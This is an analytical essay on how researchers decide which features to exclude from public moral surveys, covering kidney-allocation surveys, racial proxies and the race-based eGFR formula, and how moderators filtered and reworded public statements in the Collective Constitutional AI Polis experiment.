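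The irrelevant list includes wealth, which the Seattle committee had counted towards social worth. Contribution to society is on none of the three lists. The earlier survey had dropped it because few people mentioned it, and the preliminary results do not show whether people consider it relevant.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not exclude features just because they are on the controversial list. One of their examples of how researchers could construct hard choices between patients is to vary the number of dependent children. They also model each person's judgments separately, which lets them handle disagreement. A disputed feature can have a large weight in one person's model and none in another's, at least until somebody has to combine the models into one policy.

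### Later surveys that put the disputed features back

Some later surveys did show the public features that the 2020 study had dropped. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, tested whether people gave the same answer when they faced the same pair of kidney patients in different sessions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, took two of those pairs for an interview study and listed the six features that described each patient:

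- years of life expected from the transplant
- number of dependants
- obesity level
- weekly work hours after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- number of past serious crimes.

These comparisons showed dependants, crimes and work. Work hours are the closest of the six features to contribution to society, although Keswani and colleagues say they included them as a common stand-in for patients' satisfaction after a transplant. They also report that people in past studies, including the 2024 survey, gave work hours little or no weight, which researchers could learn only by showing them the feature.

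Many people in the 2024 survey changed their answers to these two pairs when they saw them again, and answers tended to be less stable for pairs that people found difficult. A single round of choices about hard cases may therefore give unreliable weights, which is a reason to ask more than once about accepted features such as life expectancy as well as disputed ones.

Another survey by the group included none of the three. In *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?*, Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2024) described pairs of patients who were alike except that one had abused drugs, drunk heavily, smoked or eaten unhealthily. The healthier-living patient always got the kidney, and 188 people rated on a five-point scale how responsible the other patient was for not getting it. Their ratings were 0.79 points lower on average when that patient had given up the habit after diagnosis.

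Chan and colleagues also cite the 2020 study as showing that many people think a violent criminal record and dependants should affect who gets a kidney. In that study, nine people out of 100 named criminal record and 18 named dependants. The preliminary results from 2021 support the claim better, because those respondents were asked about both features directly, but the results also show that many people disagree.

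### What interviews reveal about a fixed list

Survey answers do not show why people think a feature should count, so Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 American adults about their reasoning between January and July 2024. They asked each person to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new allocation rules and was not bound by any existing ones. The interviewer first asked an open-ended question about which features should and should not count, then asked about any the person had not mentioned from a list of nine that included age, dependants, criminal record and work hours.

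Race was not on the interviewer's list, but almost all the interviewees raised race, gender, religion or sexual orientation themselves as things that should not count, mostly because they thought using them would be unfair. Together with the preliminary survey, this makes it very likely that most Americans would say race should not count, even though the 2020 study published no figure. The interviews and survey are weaker evidence of how people would choose between patients. The 20 interviewees leaned liberal, and few people would defend racial preferences to a researcher who was recording them.

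Twelve people thought having dependants was relevant, usually because a transplant would then help more than one person. Four rejected the feature or had doubts about it, including one of the twelve. One objector said that having dependants doesn't mean a patient will "take care of the kidney", and others thought it unfair to people without children. Six people wanted to count past crimes, mainly serious violent ones. Others called a criminal record medically irrelevant, thought it unfair to hold the past against a patient, or worried that counting it would add to existing biases in society. Three would have counted a patient's contribution through work or in the community.

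Even age, which the 2020 study had treated as its most widely accepted feature, was not fully settled. Almost everyone mentioned it without prompting, but five people worried about discrimination. Two of them suggested a threshold, so that only patients much older than the others would lose priority.

After discussing the features, each person chose between patients in three pairs. The first pair was tailored to the interviewee, setting two features he or she had called relevant against each other and keeping everything else equal. In effect, Keswani and colleagues screened the features by each person's own standards. The other two pairs came from the 2024 survey and were the same for everyone, so people saw features they had just called irrelevant. Most of them dismissed work hours when choosing.

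This suggests that respondents can do some of the screening themselves, but one interviewee shows why researchers can't rely on it. This person said work hours should not matter, but then got stuck on them in the second pair and began treating them as a sign of quality of life. The person may have lapsed or may have found a good reason to count work hours, and a researcher couldn't tell which from the choice alone. Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion during the interview, often when asked for their reasons.

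A fixed list of features also hides differences between people who agree that a feature belongs on it. Some interviewees cared about past drinking and smoking because these might predict how well a patient would look after the new kidney. Others wanted to hold patients to account for harming themselves. A hospital that accepts the first reason but rejects the second cannot act on that view if the list has only one entry for "past behaviour". It would do better to split the entry into likely care of the kidney and fault, and ask about each. Time on the waiting list could be split in the same way, since people used it to stand for urgency, suffering already endured, or a fair place in the queue.

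People also disagreed about how a feature should count. For some, having one dependant mattered as much as having several. One interviewee said that one child's suffering at losing a parent was already enormous, and did not want to weigh it against the suffering of two. Others counted dependants only if they were young. Half of the interviewees used a cut-off like this or gave a feature an effect that did not rise steadily with its value. A model that adds a fixed amount for each dependant would misrepresent them, even if they all agreed that dependants belong on the list.

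Six people were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their choice. If a survey leaves out a fact someone needs, that person has to guess and may guess differently next time.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers should model each person's way of deciding individually and supplement surveys with short interviews. That would give a truer picture of what people think, but a hospital still needs one policy for all its patients. They suggest setting this policy through citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses a question until its members can agree. An assembly could address the disputed features openly and decide, for instance, that dependants may break a tie between two patients but may never outweigh medical need. A list that marks each feature as in or out cannot express such a rule. Three interviewees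 had already proposed something similar, giving little or no weight to features that seemed unfair or using them only to break ties.

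## How an excluded feature can still affect the result

Leaving race out of a kidney allocation survey stops respondents from choosing by race directly, but race can still affect the result. A permitted feature may be more common in one racial group than another, so any weight on it shifts kidneys between the groups even if nobody is thinking about race. Respondents may also guess a patient's race from the other facts they are given and act on the guess.

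### Permitted features that stand in for excluded ones

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give postal codes as an example. Where people live correlates with race and wealth, so a model that uses postal codes can favour white or rich patients without any data on race or wealth. A permitted feature that stands in for an excluded one in this way is called a proxy.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. A hospital has 55 kidneys for 200 patients, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. In the hospital's survey, people who knew nothing about the groups preferred patients living within an hour of the hospital, so its program puts those patients first. Because there are 110 of them for 55 kidneys, the program draws lots among them.

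| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Live nearby | 70 | 40 |
| Live far away | 30 | 60 |
| Expected kidneys | 35 | 20 |

Every nearby patient has a 50% chance, whichever group he or she belongs to. Yet 35% of group A can expect a kidney, compared with 20% of group B. The gap is the difference between the groups' shares of nearby patients, multiplied by the advantage of living nearby:

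$$(0.70 - 0.40) \times (0.50 - 0) = 0.15$$

A heavily weighted feature can produce a noticeable gap between groups even if it correlates only weakly with group membership and no respondent has any opinion about group B.

### Respondents who guess what the survey leaves out

Now suppose a respondent knows how many people in each group live far away. Of the 90 distant patients, 60 belong to group B, so the respondent can guess that a distant patient is from group B and be right two times out of three. Of the 110 nearby patients, only 40 belong to group B, or about 36%. Someone who dislikes group B can act on that dislike by turning down distant patients. The model will treat those choices as a preference about distance and give distance more weight, which widens the gap between the groups.

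Survey researchers have studied this kind of guessing. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a description information equivalent if switching between them leaves people's beliefs about the background facts unchanged. If *Z* is 1 for one version and 0 for the other, and *B<sub>i</sub>* is what respondent *i* believes about those facts, the condition is

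$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0)$$

They expect many surveys to fail this condition, because people know that features occur together in the real world and infer the missing ones from those they are shown.

In July 2015 the researchers tested this on 3,080 Americans, using a story about a country six months away from its first nuclear bomb. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. All were asked whether they would support using force against it. They were also asked what they thought the country had been like ten years earlier on ten other characteristics, including region, wealth, religion and race. The basic story mentioned none of these, yet the two groups gave different answers on all ten, and those who read about a democracy were more likely to imagine a mostly white and Christian population.

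Telling people to treat the situation as general, not as a real country in the news, did not help. Adding details to the story about the country's military strength, trade and alliances reduced the guessing about those subjects but left large differences on region, wealth, religion, race and oil. The most successful version gave an accidental cause for the type of government. An officer shot the president, who either died, and the army took over, or survived, and the country stayed democratic.

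In this experiment, the guessing did not change the main conclusion. In every version, people were less willing to attack a democracy, and the effect was slightly larger in the assassination story. Evidence that respondents guess therefore does not by itself show that the guesses decide their answers.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, 156 people read a description of a welfare applicant whose name, such as Emily or Latoya, signaled race. Another 312 people read a version that also rated the applicant as a poor or excellent worker. With the rating, people's assumptions about the applicant's work experience and criminal convictions differed less by name. Their assumptions about whether she had grown up poor and whether she was likely to have another child soon still differed by name. Here people guessed other features from race, whereas the worry in a kidney survey is that they guess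 race from other features.

These results also affect how to interpret a feature's weight. In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary many attributes at once to estimate the effect of each, much as the kidney researchers varied age, drinking and health. Dafoe and colleagues treat this as an elaborate way of adding details. It settles respondents' beliefs about the attributes shown and closely related ones, but not about the rest. The estimated effect of drinking may therefore shrink if researchers add life expectancy to the descriptions, because respondents no longer have to guess it from the drinking. Listing more attributes is only a partial solution, since it may tire respondents and makes implausible combinations more likely.

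Describing an accidental cause could work for some patient features. For example, if the description said that a housing lottery had sent the patient to a distant town, the distance would reveal little about race. The method does not work for race itself because, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, it is hard to imagine a process that assigns race at random.

Researchers could instead tell respondents each patient's race, estimate its weight along with the others, and then set that weight to zero before using the model. Respondents would not need to guess race from distance or drinking. However, they would know that the researchers could see whether they chose by race, and some would answer more carefully.

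### A survey that signalled race through names

In *Who's to Blame?*, Sylvester and Haeder (2025) surveyed 4,177 Americans in March and April 2022 about patients who needed transplants for different reasons. They didn't state the patients' race or ethnicity, but signalled it with names that people would associate with a particular group. They generally found no difference in attitudes by the patient's race or ethnicity.

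Neuroscience News' *Public Favors Some Organ Recipients Over Others* describes the design in more detail. Each respondent read about four patients:

- one with a genetic condition that had destroyed his kidneys
- one who had worked in a coal mine all his life and needed a lung
- one who was very ill with Covid-19, had not been vaccinated and needed a lung
- one with alcohol use disorder who needed a liver.

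The names, which another study had tested, were Ronny Nielsen, DeShawn Washington, Luis Hernandez and Yang Chen. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether each patient should be eligible for a transplant. The miner generally received the most support, followed by the kidney patient, the Covid patient and the patient with alcohol use disorder. In the few cases where race or ethnicity made a difference, it seemed to favour minority patients slightly.

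The comparison between the miner and the Covid patient is the most informative about blame because both needed a lung. In the other comparisons, the patients differ in both the cause of their illness and the organ they need, and people may have views about livers that have nothing to do with drinking.

The finding on race is reassuring, but it has limits. Respondents rated each patient's eligibility without having to choose between patients, so someone with a mild racial preference could still rate everyone as eligible. The names may also have made some people careful. And because the survey measured responses to a racial cue, it did not test whether people guess race when a description mentions only drinking or distance.

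Conservatives and people who scored high on racial resentment distinguished between the patient with alcohol use disorder and the unvaccinated patient, while liberals and people low in resentment generally did not. This might mean that racial attitudes affect how people judge drinking. A simpler explanation is that vaccination had become a political issue by 2022, but the pattern is consistent with both.

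Kidney researchers could test for guessing more directly by asking respondents, after they have made their choices, what race they imagined each patient to be. If respondents imagine heavy drinkers as one race more often than they do light drinkers, the weight they give to drinking may include some prejudice.

### Keeping the excluded data for an audit

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose hiding race from both the respondents and the model but keeping a record of it for checking. An auditor would compare a Black patient's probability of getting a kidney with a white patient's, "other features being equal", and the researchers would then correct the model for any bias. The system as a whole therefore still needs data on race. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect some bias to remain after this, but think it is much harder to correct in people than in a program.

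The result of such an audit depends on which other features the auditor holds equal. If the auditor holds equal every feature the model uses, a model that excludes race will always pass, because it gives the same score to any two patients with the same features. In the invented example, nearby patients have a 50% chance in both groups and distant patients have no chance in either, so this audit would find no bias. It could still detect a surgeon overriding the program in favour of white patients.

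If the auditor does not hold distance equal, the 15-point gap appears. Whether this gap is bias depends on whether distance is a good reason for favouring one patient over another. Researchers make the same kind of judgment when they draw up the list of features, but the auditor can also see how distance affects each group. It would also be a mistake to treat every gap as bias, because a group with more patients in urgent need ought to receive more kidneys.

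The people who chose the features could make this judgment before the audit by stating which differences between patients justify different outcomes. They could also ask the public. Someone who thinks distance should count may change their mind after learning that counting it leaves group B, half of the patients, with only 20 of the 55 kidneys.

Comparing outcomes also cannot show why a weight is large. The 15-point gap would look the same whether respondents cared about travel or were using distance to avoid group B. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about what respondents assumed.

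A proxy is hardest to correct for when it is medically relevant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of transplants succeed in nearby patients but only 60% in distant ones, who miss more check-ups. Putting nearby patients first then gives an average of 49.5 successful transplants.

It could ignore distance and draw lots among all 200 patients. Each group would then receive 27.5 kidneys on average, but successful transplants would fall to about 42.

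It could keep putting nearby patients first but reserve half the kidneys for each group. The number of successful transplants would stay at 49.5, but a nearby patient in group B would have a 69% chance of a kidney, compared with 39% for a nearby patient in group A. Patients who were otherwise alike would now have different chances because of their group membership, which the researchers had excluded.

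The hospital could also pay for distant patients to travel to their check-ups. If they then did as well as everyone else, there would be no medical reason to favour nearby patients, and the hospital could draw lots among all 200 without losing any transplants. The housewife from Walla Walla in the Seattle case needed this kind of help because her family could not afford to move closer to treatment, and changing the weights in a model could not have provided it.

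### The race term in the kidney-function formula

A medically relevant feature can also carry information about race because of how doctors measure it. This happened in the United States with a formula doctors used to estimate kidney function, though that example comes from medical practice rather than a public survey.

Doctors commonly use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. This estimate is called eGFR, and a lower number means worse disease. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022), a briefing for the board of the national transplant network, explains that an adult on the transplant list starts to build up waiting time once their eGFR is 20 or lower, or when they start regular dialysis if that comes first. Patients who start building up waiting time earlier generally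 get a kidney sooner.

For years, two widely used formulas raised the estimate of kidney function for Black patients. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* gives the multipliers as 1.159 and 1.210. A Black patient's unadjusted result therefore had to fall to about 17.3 under the first formula, or 16.5 under the second, before the adjusted figure reached 20. Poff gives the example of a patient who scores 22 with the race term and 19 without it, and only the 19 is low enough for the patient to start accruing waiting time for a transplant. According to AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test helps Black* (2026), the adjustment came from some small studies and a false theory about racial differences in creatinine.

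Nearly everyone in the Duke group's preliminary survey accepted time on the waiting list as a reason for priority. If a hospital had used weights from such a survey while the formulas still included a race term, Black patients who had lost waiting time because of that term would also have lost priority, even though no respondent had seen anyone's race. Removing waiting time from the survey would have been a poor solution, since waiting is a good reason for priority. The error was in how waiting time was measured, which the transplant network could correct.

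The network, known as OPTN, prohibited formulas with a race term for its own purposes from July 2022. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, its board voted unanimously in December 2022 to make hospitals backdate the waiting time of Black candidates who had lost time because of the formula. The rule took effect in January 2023. OPTN explains that only candidates registered as Black are eligible because the race term did not affect anyone else's estimate. As Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would expect, the network needed to know patients' race to undo the effect of using it.

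The network's committees disagreed about which delays to correct. Some members wanted to exclude patients whose waiting time had started with dialysis, because those patients might have lost time when their doctors referred them late, which can happen to people of any race. Others replied that an inflated estimate could cause a late referral. The committees chose to include dialysis patients. Members of the kidney committee said that eligibility should depend on records showing that an earlier estimate would have crossed the threshold without the race term. This test is clearer than comparing Black and white patients' overall waiting times because it isolates the formula's effect, but it leaves every other cause of delay uncorrected.

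In *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, Howell (2023) counted 6,103 completed corrections in the first six months, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Howell also found that deaths among Black candidates on the waiting list fell from 4.99 to 4.42 per 100 patient-years after the network stopped using the race term. Deaths fell in every other group as well, so Howell warns that the policy change may not be the cause.

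A later study, led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi, provides better evidence because it compared trends for Black candidates with trends for everyone else. HCPLive reports that the study covered 181,314 candidates. Black candidates' transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0) when the correction began, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. White patients still had the highest transplant rate, according to AP.

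AP reports that less than a third of Black candidates received a correction, although the counts in HCPLive's report, 21,119 out of 56,344, give 37%. Khazanchi told AP that some of the others may have gone without one because they learned of their kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to correct. Khazanchi also suggested that some hospitals may have had more resources than others for searching old records.

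The network had considered collecting data that would have helped distinguish between these explanations. Poff describes a proposal to make each hospital list all its Black candidates and mark which ones it had judged eligible. The committees settled for a signed statement that the hospital had done the review, because collecting new data would have required another round of public comment and delayed the corrections.

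The dispute over responsibility has reached the courts. In July 2026, a patient began a proposed class action against a Seattle hospital operator and the United Network for Organ Sharing, the organisation that ran the transplant network (Riley, 2026, *Organ Network, Hospital Sued Over Racial Kidney Criteria*). By September, the organisation was seeking to have the claims against it dismissed, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores (Riley, 2026, *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*).

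## Moderating statements in the Polis constitution experiment

The kidney researchers decided what to leave out before anyone chose between patients. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the 2023 chatbot experiment, were still removing and rewriting statements after the public had voted. Moderators accepted 275 of the 1,127 statements submitted, and the final list had 75 principles.

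| Stage | Rule | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Participants had recently read about generative AI and discussed it | 1,002 people |
| Seeding | The organisers wrote the first statements | 21 seed statements |
| Submission | Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one | 1,127 statements |
| Moderation | Seven published criteria | 275 statements |
| Selection | Highest consensus scores, up to a fixed number of ideas | 95 distinct ideas |
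| Editing | Merge similar ideas and reword them for training | 75 principles |

Moderators rejected 852 statements, or 76%.

The organisers had already narrowed the range of possible statements by choosing who could write them. Their recruitment questions required a person to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues describe the questions as a way to keep out people unfamiliar with generative AI, but the questions also excluded people who knew about ChatGPT and hadn't talked about it lately. Huang and colleagues assumed that the questions would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, which is a far easier test to pass. They had a practical reason to be strict, since pilots without the questions produced more spam. They balanced the sample by age, gender,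 income and geography, but not by race, which the survey company's tools did not track.

The organisers also removed some participants after the vote. Polis had sorted 1,094 people into two opinion groups, and the final count is 1,002, so they probably removed about 90. Huang and colleagues call these people "invalid" in Anthropic's post but don't explain why.

### Seven criteria, one of them moral

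The organisers chose their moderation criteria in advance. In Anthropic's post, Huang and colleagues list seven kinds of statement that moderators removed:

- hateful
- nonsensical
- duplicate
- irrelevant
- poorly formatted
- technically infeasible
- about what the product can do, as opposed to the values it should follow.

Only the first ground is plainly moral. Nonsensical, duplicate and poorly formatted statements are unclear or redundant, and the last three kinds are out of scope. Huang and colleagues use a slightly different list in the later paper. Their category "hateful or offensive" is broader, because a crude joke can offend people without denying anyone equal standing. They also treat technical infeasibility as a form of irrelevance.

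They disclose only a few examples of what the moderators did:

| Statement | Decision | Ground that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI should report illegal activity" | Removed | Out of scope, because the chatbot cannot report anything |
| "The AI should be up to date with all current events" | Removed | Out of scope, because a written principle cannot supply news |
| A rule to take all information from the latest database | Removed | Out of scope, as infeasible or about product capabilities |
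| A rule to restrict people with criminal records and limit illegal uses | Removed | Several possible grounds |
| "Never sexually harass" | Reworded | Badly phrased |

The rule about criminal records is the hardest to classify because it contains two proposals. The first is that "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record", which a moderator could have rejected as out of scope, as unclear or on moral grounds. The second is a design that "limits illegal activities using the product", which is an ordinary rule for a chatbot. Other participants proposed much the same thing, and a principle against encouraging unlawful acts reached the final list, so a moderator could have removed the second proposal as a duplicate.

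The Computational Democracy Project's guide, one of the sources for the moderators' criteria, recommends splitting a statement like this one. Had the moderators done so, they would have had to decide what was wrong with the first half. Huang and colleagues list the statement among their subjective judgment calls but do not say which criterion it failed, so readers cannot tell whether the organisers thought the public should never vote on such a restriction or only that it did not belong in this survey.

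The moderators rewrote "Never sexually harass" as "The AI should never sexually harass users". This is a sensible fix, but it narrows the rule, because the original could also have covered a chatbot that helps someone write harassing messages to a colleague.

### Statements that could have failed but went to a vote

Moderators accepted some statements that the criteria could have excluded. Participants voted on whether AI should have emotion, which is at least as technically doubtful as having up-to-date news, and on whether it should be an ordained minister. Both proposals lost. Participants also voted on whether the AI should speak all languages, although that rule is about product capabilities.

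One accepted statement of this kind affected the trained model. The final list includes a preference for responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". The chatbot could not learn from its conversations, just as it could not follow the news, but a reply to a user from the model trained on the list described it as designed to learn continuously. If the moderators had applied their test of technical feasibility to this statement, they would have had a good reason to reject or reword it.

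The moderators also accepted a statement that AI should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. They could have rejected it as irrelevant, because it concerns how a company trains a model and not how the model should answer. Letting people vote on it was the better choice. It failed for lack of support, so nobody can reasonably claim that the moderators suppressed it.

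That decision follows standard Polis advice. The Computational Democracy Project's *Extremism* tells moderators to keep opinions they consider extreme unless these are abusive or hateful. A Polis vote is partly meant to find out how extreme an opinion is, and half the population may turn out to share it. People with extreme views also tend to agree with many other statements, which organisers would not learn if they removed those people's proposals. However, the advice does not define "hateful", and moderators may be quick to judge an opinion hateful because they dislike it.

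### The unknown number of hateful statements

Neither the paper nor Anthropic's post breaks down the 852 rejected statements by reason for removal. The share removed as hateful is therefore unknown and could be zero, so the total does not measure how much prejudice the public submitted.

Huang and colleagues released anonymised data and the code they used to build the constitution, and they say in Anthropic's post that the release covers the data before and after processing. The kidney researchers published much less about excluded features. The table of accepted statements lists each statement's number, author number, votes and moderation status, but not the moderator's reason. A reader who has the text of a rejected statement can guess the reason, but the guess would be unreliable for a case like the rule about criminal records.

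It is also unclear whether the rejected statements had received votes, since neither account reports which moderation setting the organisers used.

The released table gives some indirect evidence about why moderators rejected statements. Polis appears to number statements in order of arrival. After the 21 seeds, moderators accepted 79 of the next 216 statements (37%) and 175 of the 679 after that (26%). Duplicates would explain the fall, because later participants had fewer new ideas left to propose. Hateful statements probably would not become more common in the same way.

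The last accepted statement is number 915. If the numbering covers all 1,127 statements, moderators accepted none of the final 211. That run is too long to be chance, and duplicates alone probably cannot explain it. The moderators may have decided that they had enough statements, or stopped reviewing new ones. The Computational Democracy Project advises organisers to close submissions when duplicates accumulate and to warn participants beforehand. If the organisers stopped accepting statements without closing submissions, late participants would have been writing statements that could not be accepted.

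The 76% also overstates how many ideas moderators removed. Participants often submitted the same idea in different words, so an idea could remain even when moderators rejected most of the statements expressing it. Rewording also inflates the figure if the organisers followed the usual method of rejecting the original and entering the new version as a seed, because one idea then counts as both a rejection and an acceptance. The table supports this explanation, since all 21 original seeds share an author number with 12 of the next 79 accepted statements, which suggests that the organisers entered those 12 too. Some may have been reworded submissions, and others may have been extra seeds.

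### Seed statements that most participants saw

The organisers drew seven of their 21 original seed statements from Anthropic's own constitution. They wrote the rest to cover a range of views, including views on rights, dangers to humanity and matters likely to divide people. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably did not materially affect the result, because the seeds were only a small part of the 275 accepted statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see them.

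They did not test this claim, and the released votes contradict part of it. The seed about putting the common good before individual rights received 953 votes from about a thousand participants. The seed about correcting historical injustices received 939, and the one about prioritising marginalised communities received 926. The 21 seeds received 8,114 votes in total, about a fifth of all votes and an average of 386 each. No other accepted statement received more than 119.

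Some of this difference arose because the seeds were available from the beginning. The order in which the software shows statements also matters. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* describes a priority for new statements, which would have favoured participants' own proposals. But the Project's *Semi Randomly* says that divisive statements are also more likely to appear. The organisers had deliberately included divisive seeds, so participants continued to see them.

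The software treated some divisive seeds differently from others. The seed that put individual liberty before collective welfare received only 131 votes, about a seventh as many as its opposite. Huang and colleagues present the two as conflicting statements that both failed to win consensus, which is accurate, but the public considered the liberty seed far less thoroughly.

Nine of the 21 seed statements also became principles or parts of principles in the public's constitution, including five of the seven that came from Anthropic's constitution. For example, Anthropic's constitution opposed torture, slavery and cruelty. The organisers turned this into a seed statement, participants approved it, and it became a principle. Huang and colleagues later found that the two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts, and some of that overlap consists of ideas the organisers had put to the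 public themselves.

The public might have included these ideas anyway. Participants approved all nine by large majorities, and some wrote similar statements, such as "Everyone should be treated equally well". But the rule against duplicates gives an advantage to whoever writes first. If a seed already opposes racist remarks, moderators may reject a participant's version as a duplicate, and participants then vote on the organisers' wording.

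The divisive seeds could have influenced the result even though they failed. Polis fills in missing votes with a statement's average, so a divisive statement that almost everyone voted on influences the opinion groups more than one that few people saw. The groups in turn affect every consensus score. To measure the effect, the organisers could have randomly assigned participants to separate conversations, given each conversation different seeds, and compared the resulting principles.

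### Removing statements after the vote

A high consensus score did not guarantee a statement a place on the final list. Huang and colleagues explain that after the vote they filtered for statements they could turn into training principles. Two statements in the released votes may have been excluded for this reason. Participants voted 111 to 5, with one pass, for "AI should cite the sources of the information it is providing, when possible". Its estimated agreement was 0.94 in one group and 0.97 in the other, for a consensus score of 0.91. A statement that the AI should speak all languages scored 0.80. Both were well above the cutoff of 0.723, but neither is among the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*.

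These statements were probably excluded because they asked for capabilities. Training a model to prefer responses with citations does not ensure that the sources exist, and no principle can teach a model a language missing from its training data. The paper's examples of excluded statements all lost on votes, so a reader could easily miss this second round of exclusions. These omissions are the most troubling in the experiment because the organisers knew that almost everyone wanted the AI to cite its sources. They could have kept the request on a separate list for Anthropic's product team.

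The organisers stopped at 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution, because they were unsure whether training would work with a much longer or less dense document. They considered keeping every statement and giving the popular ones more weight, but chose to match the number of ideas because this made the two trained models easier to compare.

This is a reasonable way to design an experiment, but it let the size of the company's document determine how many of the public's statements were included. The level of public agreement could have supported a longer or shorter list. The median score among accepted statements was 0.70, so more than half fell below the cutoff. "The AI should know and respect all religions" narrowly missed it with a score of 0.722. Its omission made little practical difference because a broader principle about accepting people of different religions was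 included.

### Merging and rewording what people had approved

Three people independently merged similar statements, then settled their disagreements by consensus. Ten statements about bias and objectivity became four principles. The organisers did not want an idea to gain extra influence in training just because many participants had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. Anthropic's own constitution allowed more repetition and used the word "harmless" six times. In Anthropic's post, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and they are unsure whether they made the right choice.

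Merging also produced principles that nobody had voted on in their final form. One combines three statements and favours the response that "encourages the common good between humans", inspires peaceful dialogue and helps communities to flourish. This reverses the usual advice to split statements that contain several ideas, although the organisers combined them after voting had ended. Each part had enough support, but the grader model used in training had to apply all of them together, even if one response was better for dialogue and the other for the common good.

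A merger can also change an idea. One merger replaced the statement that the AI should be fair with one that required it to be "fair and impartial". Some people think fairness requires giving extra help to those who have been treated badly, which is a reason not to be impartial. A participant with that view could have agreed with the shorter statement and rejected the longer one.

Finally, the organisers reworded the statements to begin "Choose the response that", trying to change as little as possible. The change is trivial for a statement such as "AI should be respectful" but larger for a prohibition. One participant proposed an absolute ban, "Never sexually harass". After two rounds of rewording, it had become a preference for the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This principle compares responses by how users might see them, so it still favours one even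 if both amount to harassment.

The new form also changed the meaning of some statements that could have been about the product. "AI should be accessible for people with disabilities" might mean that the website should work with a screen reader. The merged principle is to choose the response that is most understanding, accessible and flexible towards people with disabilities, so it doesn't cover the website. This is kinder to the author than rejecting the statement for being about product capabilities, but it slightly changes the request.

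The organisers considered a standard template that would have asked for the response most consistent with the participant's exact words. It would have avoided much of this editing. They decided against it because it departed from the style of Anthropic's constitution, which they knew worked in training.

### How other Polis organisers moderate

The Computational Democracy Project's guide gives efficiency as the main reason to moderate. If a moderator removes a line of random letters, thousands of participants can vote on something else. Polis can work without any moderation. The guide recommends allowing two similar statements when they differ in meaning, and writing a basic rubric so that participants know what to expect and moderators are consistent.

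The guide has no rule against technically infeasible proposals. The chatbot organisers needed one because they had decided beforehand to use statements only to train a model. They therefore rejected many requests that a company could have acted on in some other way. A city that asks residents about traffic, by contrast, can pass an unexpected proposal to another department.

Huang and colleagues also cite the policy of the Crowd Wisdom Project, which runs Polis conversations, as a basis for their criteria. A version of that policy on one of the group's sites forbids personal attacks, hate speech, harassment and "any form of discrimination". Taken literally, the last phrase would require moderators to reject any proposal to treat people with criminal records differently, including many that are lawful and widely debated. The chatbot organisers' word "hateful" is a better test because it leaves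 more for the public to decide.

The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* lists criteria that the chatbot organisers did not use. Moderators reject statements that reveal private information or make factual claims that are hard to verify. The university includes hate speech among statements that may put participants at risk, so its concern is for the people who would read it. Inputs are called inadmissible for a different reason, which is that counting them would be wrong. A kidney researcher can ask privately whether race should matter without exposing other respondents to the answers. Polis participants have to read a hateful statement to vote on it, so both reasons apply there.

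Published totals from other consultations are rarely detailed enough for a close comparison. Moderators kept about half of the statements in the Taiwanese consultation on Uber and a quarter in the chatbot experiment. The chatbot experiment's participants were strangers recruited by a survey company, who may have written more nonsense and repeated each other more often, so the difference does not show that its moderators were stricter.

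A much larger Polis consultation took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 2025. According to *We Asked. You answered*, the report on its results, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes in 33 days on the future of the surrounding county. That is about 131 votes each, compared with a reported average of 34 in the chatbot experiment. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports 3,940 "unique ideas". These headline figures do not include how many submissions moderators rejected or why, so they cannot show whether a quarter is an unusually low share to keep.

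### Moderation by software

Reviewing the 3,940 ideas in the Bowling Green consultation at one minute each would take a person about 66 hours, before counting duplicates and spam, so organisers might want software to help. A Google tool called Sensemaker, which uses the Gemini language model, helped to analyse the ideas and write the report. Google Cloud claims that the tool saved 28 days of work on average, but Google sells the service, so this is not an independent estimate. Summaries can also affect what the public appears to have said, much as merging did in the chatbot experiment, because they may omit ideas that people voted for.

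A language model could also moderate submissions if organisers gave it their criteria and asked it to accept or reject each one. It would need to see the statements already accepted to find duplicates. It should be good at recognising random letters. The rule about criminal records would be harder, because the model would need to recognise that it contains two proposals that raise different problems, and recommend splitting them.

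Organisers could test such a model by comparing its decisions with those of human moderators, but the overall rate of agreement would be misleading. A program that rejected all 1,127 statements in the chatbot experiment would have agreed with the moderators 76% of the time. The comparison also assumes that the moderators were right. If a model rejected the rule about criminal records, its decision would be scored as correct even if the moderators should have split the statement in two.

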